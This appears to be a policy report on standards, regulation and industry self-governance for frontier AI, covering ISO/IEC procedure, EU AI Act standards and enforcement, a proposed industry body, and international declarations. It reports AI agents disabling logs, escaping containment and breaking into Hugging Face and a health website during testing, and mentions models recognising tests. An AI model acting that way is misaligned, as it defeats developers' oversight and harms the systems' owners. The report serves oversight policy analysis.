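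The argument from control is more promising because it doesn't require anyone to know the model's true goals. Testers can play the part of a misbehaving agent, try to disable the logs, and count how often the company's monitors catch them. Their results could support a claim about one agent in one setting, with limited access to tools and data, but not a general claim that the model is safe. Even the narrower claim requires testers who are at least as resourceful as the model, and that looks hard to achieve after the Hugging Face break-in.

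Safety cases also lack an agreed pass mark, so two reviewers could read the same document and reach opposite conclusions. A standard could narrow the disagreement by listing questions that companies must answer in every safety case, including how many of the tests the model appeared to recognise as tests and what would prevent a disaster if the company were wrong about the model's tendencies.

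## What do formal standards bodies and the EU process produce?

Before companies can all answer the same questions about their models, somebody has to write those questions and get others to accept them. ISO and IEC do this for many other products, and the European Union lets companies use some standards to show that they comply with its laws. For AI, the formal bodies have mostly produced rules about how organisations should work. The closest thing to a common rule on loss of control is a European code of practice, which came out of a separate and much quicker process.

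### How a draft becomes an ISO/IEC standard

The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies with one vote each. The ISO/IEC Directives (2026) require P-members, the countries that take an active part in a committee, to vote on its drafts, and allow other countries to vote in the last two ballots.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two thirds of the P-members voting must agree to start, and at least four or five must supply experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if urgent |
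| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | No fixed period |
| Committee draft | Countries comment until the chair judges that there is consensus | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on a final text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks |

The default voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, not counting the time to write the draft and answer comments. A project lapses automatically if it hasn't reached the approval stage after 36 months, unless the committee obtains its one extension of up to a year. Anthropic went through nine versions of its safety policy in less than 36 months.

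Consensus doesn't require everyone to agree. The chair must try to resolve sustained opposition from any important group, but can go ahead if the attempt fails. In the later ballots, at least two thirds of the votes from P-members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against.

Suppose that only P-members vote, with 22 for and 8 against. The draft passes the first test with 73.3% in favour but fails the second with 26.7% against. The committee could then revise the draft and hold another eight-week vote, go back to an earlier stage, publish a weaker type of document or give up.

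When only P-members vote, the second test is stricter because it requires 75% approval. The first test can decide the result when other countries also vote. If P-members split 13 to 7, only 65% of them are in favour, so the draft fails the first test even if 20 other countries all vote for it.

Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count. If one of the eight opponents in the first example gave no technical comments, the count would be 22 to 7, the share against would fall to 24.1%, and the draft would pass. Requiring comments stops countries from blocking a standard without explanation, but it suits some objections better than others, since a country that thinks a pass mark exposes its people to too much danger has to express that as a technical comment.

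A committee can publish two kinds of document more quickly than a full standard. A Technical Specification, the type planned for Singapore's test method, needs approval from two thirds of the P-members voting in an eight-week ballot. A Publicly Available Specification needs only a simple majority, and the committee can adopt one that an outside organisation has already written. An industry group could therefore get its own text through ISO fairly quickly, but with less scrutiny than a full standard receives. JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, also works under a supplement from ISO/IEC (2024), so some details may differ for AI.

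### What a 42001 certificate covers

SC 42's main publications so far include a vocabulary (ISO/IEC 22989), guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894), and a management standard (ISO/IEC 42001). To be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must adopt an AI policy and give named people responsibility for it. It must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on individuals and society, choose controls, and justify leaving out any that the standard lists. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what has gone wrong.

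If the rule is that an agent must not switch off its logs, a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 should be able to show that it considered this risk, chose a control and checked whether the control worked. But the standard doesn't set a number of test runs or a maximum failure rate. A company that accepted one failure in a hundred, and recorded its reasons, could in principle keep its certificate. The certificate can also stay valid when the company releases a new model that behaves quite differently.

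The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires makers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission considered whether 42001 could meet this requirement and ruled it unsuitable, because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what the management system is for. An organisation managing risks to its own objectives may treat a lost contract and an injured customer as the same kind of problem, while the AI Act addresses harm to people.

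### Company frameworks beside risk management standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. These include ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO 31000 to AI, and ISO 14971, which covers medical devices.

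The two kinds of document share an outline but differ in detail. Both give senior people responsibility, have the organisation compare an assessed danger with some criterion and choose safeguards, and provide for revision. Both also allow the organisation to draw on what it knows about similar products.

| Step | Company frameworks | Risk management standards |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | Mostly a fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | A procedure meant to find new risks as well as known ones |
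| Deciding what is acceptable | Capability thresholds in words, with little justification | Criteria that refer to likelihood and severity |
| Analysis | Mainly tests of the model, with early warning signs that trigger deeper tests | Several methods together, but little about testing AI models |
| Safeguards | Specific measures, such as misuse filters and staged release | General principles, plus a duty to justify the choice |
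| Revision | Whenever the company decides | Every five years at ISO |

The frameworks include some things that the general standards lack, such as testing by outsiders and channels for reporting serious incidents. The standards are better at making an organisation explain itself. They call for enough money and staff for the work, a record of how the organisation reached a decision, and an assessment of the danger that remains after it has added safeguards. Some companies do parts of this. Microsoft, for example, compares the risk before and after safeguards, and OpenAI explains how it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

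Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two. A future standard could keep capability thresholds but require each company to explain why it chose them, what probability and severity of harm they correspond to, and which decisions can follow from a test. The group compared only documents. Some of its members come from organisations that work on standards, including the Standards Council of Canada, so their faith in standards isn't surprising.

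The proposal would supply the missing explanations more easily than the missing numbers. Ziosi and colleagues point out that aviation regulators accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. With the sampling method from the log example, a tester would need about 3 billion runs without a failure to support a limit of one failure per billion runs for an AI agent. If a standard required companies to give a probability for loss of control today, most of their answers would be guesses. The standard could still usefully require them to show how they arrived at those guesses.

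### Europe's harmonised standards

Since 1985, EU product laws have tended to state essential requirements and leave the technical detail to European standards bodies. The AI Act uses this method for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write a standard, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the finished text and can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a standard listed there gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers.

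This gives a formal standard much more force than 42001 has by itself. But the Commission's request covers high-risk systems, such as a bank's credit-scoring system, and not the general-purpose models behind them. It therefore doesn't address whether a frontier model might sabotage its developer's research.

The work is also late. The Commission made its first request in May 2023. When it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with the standards' scope, the level of detail in their technical requirements and how they fitted together. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports that in September 2025 the technical board postponed new proposals unrelated to the Commission's request.

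CEN and CENELEC (2025) then introduced a temporary fast track. If countries approve a draft at the enquiry stage, the organisations can publish it without a final vote, and comments have to wait for the next version. The technical board also asked JTC 21 to have small groups of already active experts finish the texts. CMS, a law firm, reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. Their worry is reasonable, because a serious mistake found during the enquiry may remain in the published standard.

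The first of the standards, EN 18286 on quality management, was open for comment from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. It seems to have had a formal vote anyway, since the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that one closed on 11 June. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 12 July 2026 as the adoption date, more than three years after the first request.

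Other standards are further behind. The draft in CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to enquiry in May 2026. The cybersecurity draft, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), went to enquiry the same month, about eight months late, and publication is planned for January 2027. A draft on logging, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), reached enquiry more than 15 months late, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. The logging standard should make it easier for investigators to use an AI system's logs. But its stated scope is logging itself, so a system could meet it without anyone having tested whether an agent tends to switch the logs off.

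The EU has had to delay the law's high-risk duties because the standards were not ready. Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. If the logging standard appears on time, the Commission and companies will have about six months to review and adopt it, respectively, before the December 2027 date. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards fail, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so and was considering guidance instead.

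### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and make the minutes and working documents public. The Ombudsman began an inquiry that September, and it was still open on 13 May 2026, the date of the Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026).

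The European Commission answered the charge by citing a survey, launched by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. It also defended a central role for companies, arguing that turning a law into technical specifications takes industry expertise and that companies are the main users of those specifications.

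The survey isn't strong evidence against the complaint. The Commission has no official figures, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Under the code of conduct, participants must not reveal one another's affiliation without consent. Someone counted as "independent" in the survey could therefore be a consultant whose clients the other participants don't know about. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence in work that takes years, because people whose employers pay for their time can attend more meetings and write more of the text.

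Public money offsets some of this advantage. The EU gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, and €366,000 to ETUC, for all their work on standards, not just AI. Outsiders also hold some useful positions. ETUC leads the inclusiveness group, and Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, runs the working group on the standards for risk and quality management. But the Commission concedes that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process, and the small drafting groups of already active experts can't have made it easier for newcomers.

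Few people outside the companies know how frontier models fail in practice, so the companies' expertise justifies giving them weight in setting test methods. It doesn't justify giving them the same weight in setting pass marks, or keeping the experts' employers secret.

In Bovens's terms, the committee answers to a forum for its text. The Commission can decline to cite a standard, and the European Parliament and member states can object to it after citation. Outsiders will find it much harder to learn who argued for a weak requirement. The Commission says that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, since their members sell the finished standards.

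### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

For frontier models, the Commission instead appointed independent experts, who wrote several drafts of a Code of Practice between September 2024 and July 2025 while companies, civil society groups and academics commented. The experts missed their legal deadline by about two months, but took less than a third as long as JTC 21 needed for its first standard.

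The Code is voluntary. In August 2025 the Commission and member states accepted it as an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, according to Al-Ittihad's *بدء تطبيق قواعد الاتحاد الأوروبي على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Companies that sign get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Those that don't sign must still meet the same legal duties and show in some other way that they do.

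The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to models with systemic risk, chiefly those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Every signatory must assess such models for four dangers: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The developer has to consider the model's tendencies as well as its abilities, including whether it deceives people, pursues goals of its own or resists attempts to change them. The developer must also write a safety framework, decide before release whether the risk is acceptable, and report its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must report serious incidents and usually has to bring in outside evaluators.

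The Code goes further on alignment than anything SC 42 or JTC 21 has produced. It names specific dangers, as the frameworks do, and requires justification, as the standards do, combining the two approaches that Ziosi and colleagues compared. But it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Each company still defines its own risk levels, decides which are acceptable, and must explain that decision to a regulator.

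OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Google and Microsoft also signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Its refusal is less serious than it would be under a purely voluntary scheme, because Meta is still subject to the law. The list of more than 180 signatories that the Commission released in August 2026 belongs to a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

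### The Commission's powers and their first use

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, far more than the $1 million per violation that California allows. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

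The Commission used the first of these powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information from late August. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data.

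On 6 November the Commission sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins during testing. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still didn't know how many there had been or which had happened in Europe. It had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, and a duty to report can't do much about incidents that a company hasn't noticed.

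The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. It has not fined anyone over the incidents.

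Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act has exemptions for research and testing before a product reaches the market, and some lawyers think it doesn't apply to a model that is still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, a company's duty would begin when its containment failed, which is too late to do much good. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which obliges developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks from developing them as well as from selling them.

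The Commission also needs the means to check what companies tell it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May 2026 the Commission had no hands-on access to Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company, although Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. OpenAI had offered access to one of its own models. Since August the Commission has had the legal power to evaluate models when a company's information is insufficient, and it is building secure facilities for this work. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the AI Office is gaining 38 staff to monitor companies across the industry.

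If the Commission opens proceedings, it will have to show that OpenAI or Anthropic assessed its risks badly, and no harmonised standard for frontier models defines a good assessment. The Commission can judge the assessment against the Code and the companies' own frameworks, so the first European case on loss of control may depend heavily on promises the companies wrote themselves.

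## What would a standards body run by the companies do?

Companies could also write common rules without waiting for a regulator or a formal standards body. They could do so through a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry runs or funds to make rules for its members and discipline them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one, modelled on the organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The three already belong to an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, but it does much less.

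### Three years of the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders promised work on evaluations and a public library of solutions to support best practices and standards. The Forum lists three mandates: identifying best practices and supporting standards development, advancing research, and helping members share information with governments and others.

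The Forum has done some useful work on all three. It set up a fund for independent safety research with more than $10 million in initial commitments, according to PulseAugur's *Frontier Model Forum names new director, launches $10M AI safety fund*. It has also published technical reports on subjects such as capability testing. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, so a company that discovers a new jailbreak can now warn its competitors through an established channel.

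But the Forum hasn't produced a rule that a member could be punished for breaking. It has no common pass mark and doesn't inspect its members. After almost three years as members, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still had three different thresholds for automated AI research. Membership also didn't stop those three companies and Meta from weakening their promises to pause.

### Hassabis's proposal

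Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed something much stronger on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A month earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the model's return with no established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call".

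He wants the United States to set up a standards body that works as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above a certain level counts as frontier-class, whatever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are public. Other models are exempt.
2. The developer voluntarily shares each frontier-class model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model together with federal agencies and the US National Labs. It looks for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that an agent deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards.
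4. Once the tests have proved reliable, the government makes passing them a condition of selling a model in the United States.

The companies would help write the tests at first. Later the body would develop its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis suggests initially updating the tests every quarter, which is far faster than ISO can work. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

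The industry would pay for most of this, because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and a lot of computing power. The essay says the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Axios adds that independent members would hold a majority, and that Hassabis wanted the body working before the end of the year.

"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company could hand over its model the day before release and still comply. Testing before release would also miss much of the danger that a misaligned model poses inside the company that built it. OpenAI's agents ended their attack on Hugging Face the day before Hassabis published his plan. The attack happened during an evaluation, so a check tied to a product's release would have come too late.

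The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all welcomed the proposal within a day or so, according to TechCentral. Amodei agreed with its direction but preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom thezvi quotes in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, was disappointed by a plan to find out whether models are dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are". This is a good objection to the voluntary stage, in which a company could fail the tests and release the model anyway, but a little unfair to the final stage, when a model that failed would be shut out of the American market.

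TechCentral also points out that Hassabis doesn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. The threat of losing American customers might persuade some, but it would do little about a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download, since nobody can recall them.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without the government oversight originally planned and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for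 Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's provisional name, abbreviated as SAFA.

The companies had wanted federal oversight, and the White House had drafted an executive order. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's story. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. All of this comes from unnamed sources.

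SAFA would have four main tasks:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out what companies must do to keep the safety promises they have already made
- certifying outside auditors

These are sensible choices. The third would help with promises that are now too vague to check, and a common incident form would have helped the European Commission after the 2026 break-ins.

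The founders had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but people in the industry doubt that it has the money and expertise to keep up, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Membership was also undecided. SAFA would define "frontier model" itself, and the founders didn't expect its first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models.

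ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, about becoming chief executive. They had also approached Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. 李 names Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, among other possible leaders, but says the companies hadn't yet contacted everyone on the list. Two people under consideration as scientific advisers have relevant expertise but also possible conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes runs METR, which might seek SAFA certification as an auditor, and Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation while advising CAISI.

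Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have launched SAFA by early December 2026. They are still within their timetable, but they will miss Hassabis's target if nothing happens before the new year. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI efforts in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

### What SAFA would lack beside FINRA

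The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, nonprofit organisation funded by the brokerage firms it regulates. It works because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

To make a significant new rule, FINRA files the text with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC normally has 45 days after publication to approve the rule, reject it or open a longer review, and the longest reviews can take 240 days. FINRA's examiners then inspect firms and can demand records and sworn testimony. If they find a violation, a hearing panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

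| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms dealing with the public | Voluntary at first, then a required test for the US market | Rules undecided, with no law requiring anyone to join |
| Approval of rules | By the SEC | Federal oversight, without details | No government approval |
| Inspection | Records, testimony and visits | Tests of models before release | Support for outside tests, and perhaps its own |
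| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Exclusion from the US market in the final stage | None announced |
| Appeal | To an internal council, the SEC and a court | Not described | None announced |

Suppose both kinds of body banned agents from switching off their logs, and an auditor found an agent doing so in 50 of 1,000 runs. A body with FINRA's powers could demand the company's internal records, fine the company, and expel it, which would shut it out of the market because membership is compulsory. SAFA could withdraw a certificate or publish the result, if its members let it, but the company could keep selling the agent. In the two-firm game, SAFA might raise the chance of catching a careless firm, but the expected penalty would still be zero because there is no penalty for being caught.

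The penalty might rise above zero if large customers and insurers insisted on SAFA's approval, because losing it would then cost a company money even without a new law. Some ISO certificates already work this way. This pressure would work better on a company that sells to banks than on one that gives its model away.

Congress also could not give SAFA the missing powers and leave it unsupervised. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional to let a private body make the final decision on whether a firm may do business. If SAFA's tests became compulsory, SAFA would probably need a federal agency to oversee it, as Hassabis first proposed.

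Even supervised self-regulators miss problems. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, which he ran through an advisory business that they did not regulate. SAFA could similarly miss problems in other models if it tested only those that companies plan to release.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after the first report about SAFA, President Trump, who prefers to call AI "Super Intelligence", published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The text is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026).

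*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, from the Center for AI Safety, lists the Accord's four voluntary commitments. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, a team to oversee those controls, an outside party to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The companies will also meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Over time, according to the Accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

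The Center for AI Safety thinks the four commitments add little to what frontier companies had already promised. That is true of Anthropic and OpenAI but less true of the others, because most of the companies Stelling and colleagues examined did badly on internal audit and board oversight of risk. The Accord also covers training, which a pre-release test would not.

The document's signatories include Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed the government-backed body. They probably signed because it requires less of them. The document makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to Zuckerberg's position. The auditor reports to the company's board, so no outside body would learn of a failure unless the company or the auditor published it.

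The signatories met administration officials again on 3 December. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that sets deadlines for the companies. By 31 December they are to hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls that monitor alignment, so that models don't enter computer systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls.

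The timetable for technical controls addresses the kind of failure that occurred at Hugging Face, and the deadlines are short enough for outsiders to notice if a company misses one. But the statement calls the controls "minimum internal standards", which could mean six different sets of rules. An auditor could then confirm that each company follows its own rules without checking whether the rules are good enough.

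### Capture and open models

Two days before OpenAI confirmed its work on the standards body, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect. Gomez has his own stake in the matter, since Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere their lowest score. His question is still a good one, because SAFA's founders would fund it, choose its first leaders and decide which models it covers.

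Industry funding alone doesn't settle whether SAFA would serve the public, since brokerage firms fund FINRA too. But FINRA's bylaws require more public governors than industry ones, and the SEC can refuse a rule that favors members at the public's expense. SAFA would have no such outside check. Its first rules would also start from the founders' existing promises, which are weakest where the public most needs them to be strong. If a standard required only what the companies already do, the companies that wrote it would be certified without changing anything.

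Developers of open models complain more specifically that they could come under rules their closed competitors had already written. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next* treats the exemption for less capable models as an answer to the charge of regulatory capture. The exemption protects start-ups and universities, but an open developer would lose it by catching up with the leaders. If the rules required classifiers to screen every request, for example, no open model could comply, because its users can remove the classifiers.

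Some strict rules for open models may be justified, since a company can't withdraw published weights when it discovers a danger. But companies that lose customers to free models would be deciding how strict the rules are. Hassabis's proposal gave open-source representatives seats on the board, and SAFA could do the same without help from the government.

### Speed, expertise and the place of law

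The main argument for an industry body is that it could act faster than a committee or a legislature and would use people who understand the models. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the time between generations of models "is measured in weeks". At that speed, even a test that SAFA updated every quarter could miss a generation, and an ISO standard that took three years to develop would miss many.

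SAFA's founders have been slower to set it up than to build models. Hassabis wanted the body within months, but almost five months later it had published no rules, even though only three companies had to agree. The Accord has twice as many signatories and is further along, though it requires much less of them.

The argument from expertise is stronger, but it supports industry funding more than industry control. CAISI is reportedly short of money and specialists. A government could raise the money by charging frontier developers a fee, but it would still struggle to match the companies' salaries when hiring specialists. That is one reason to let a private body do the testing while a public one approves the pass marks.

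Robinson calls the Accord "no substitute for hard law". Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, made a similar criticism of Hassabis's voluntary stage. According to TechCentral, he argues that comparable international bodies in finance succeeded because non-compliance carried real penalties, and that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard". He also fears that such a process gives governments a way to look busy.

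There is some evidence of this in Washington, where the White House made agreement within the industry a precondition for doing more. But the companies are still asking for legislation. In November Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. The bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would require large developers to test their models and publish safety plans. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review them regularly and report imminent dangers within 72 hours.

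That is much closer to FINRA's structure than SAFA is, but the bill would displace law in other ways. It would override some state AI laws. It would also let the government block a model only when there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge and could no longer suspend a model by its own order, as it did with Fable 5.

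Governments elsewhere are already acting without SAFA. On 10 November Australia announced plans for binding rules on frontier AI, with independent evaluations, rapid incident reports, a dedicated regulator and significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government published its review of an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into an Australian health website on the same day. The plan has no draft legislation or starting date yet, so SAFA could still influence it by publishing good tests and incident forms for the new regulator to adopt.

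## What do the international agreements on frontier AI commit anyone to?

Australia can write rules for any company that sells AI there, but OpenAI, whose agents got into the Australian health website, builds its models in the United States. Governments have tried to deal with problems like this through joint declarations, some of which companies have also signed. None of the five most important texts is a treaty, and none sets a penalty for breaking a promise.

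| Text | Who signed | Main promise | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | The G7 countries agreed it, and companies may report on it | Eleven actions, from testing to marking AI-generated content | The OECD publishes companies' own answers | Nothing stated |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, and stop if a model's risks can't be kept within its limits | Nobody in particular | Nothing stated |
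| Call for Control, September 2026 | 22 political leaders | None of their own, since they call on others to act | Nobody yet | Nothing stated |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies, by the Dutch government's list | Shared evaluation methods, published findings, shutdown mechanisms | National authorities and outside evaluators, with many qualifications | Nothing stated |
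| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | No signatures, but people from at least six companies helped draft them | Ten general principles | Nobody | Nothing stated |

### Seoul and Hiroshima

Most companies' frontier safety frameworks stem from a promise made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to assess the severe risks of their models, define the thresholds at which those risks become intolerable, and explain how they would stay below them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company was to publish its framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

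This is still the firmest promise in the five texts, because it gives a condition under which a company has to stop. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them, and nobody can overrule it. Anthropic's current policy lets it continue if a careless competitor is close behind, which is hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul. Anthropic could perhaps reply that a company free to choose its thresholds may take its competitors into account, which shows how little the promise constrains companies.

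The Seoul commitments added little for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had all published frameworks before the summit. They had more effect on other companies. Nine of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues examined wrote their first framework after the summit, although not every signatory produced one.

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023 through its Hiroshima process. The code's eleven actions include testing models, reporting their limitations, securing them against theft and helping to develop international technical standards. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, added a reporting framework. Companies that take part fill in a questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers.

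The questionnaire makes it easier to compare companies, but nobody audits the answers or sets a pass mark. A company that ran ten tests to see whether its agent turns off its own logging could meet all the framework's requirements by reporting those ten tests truthfully.

### The Call for Control

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a broader appeal at the United Nations on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list (Hindustan Times, 2026).

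The leaders want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators. They want governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

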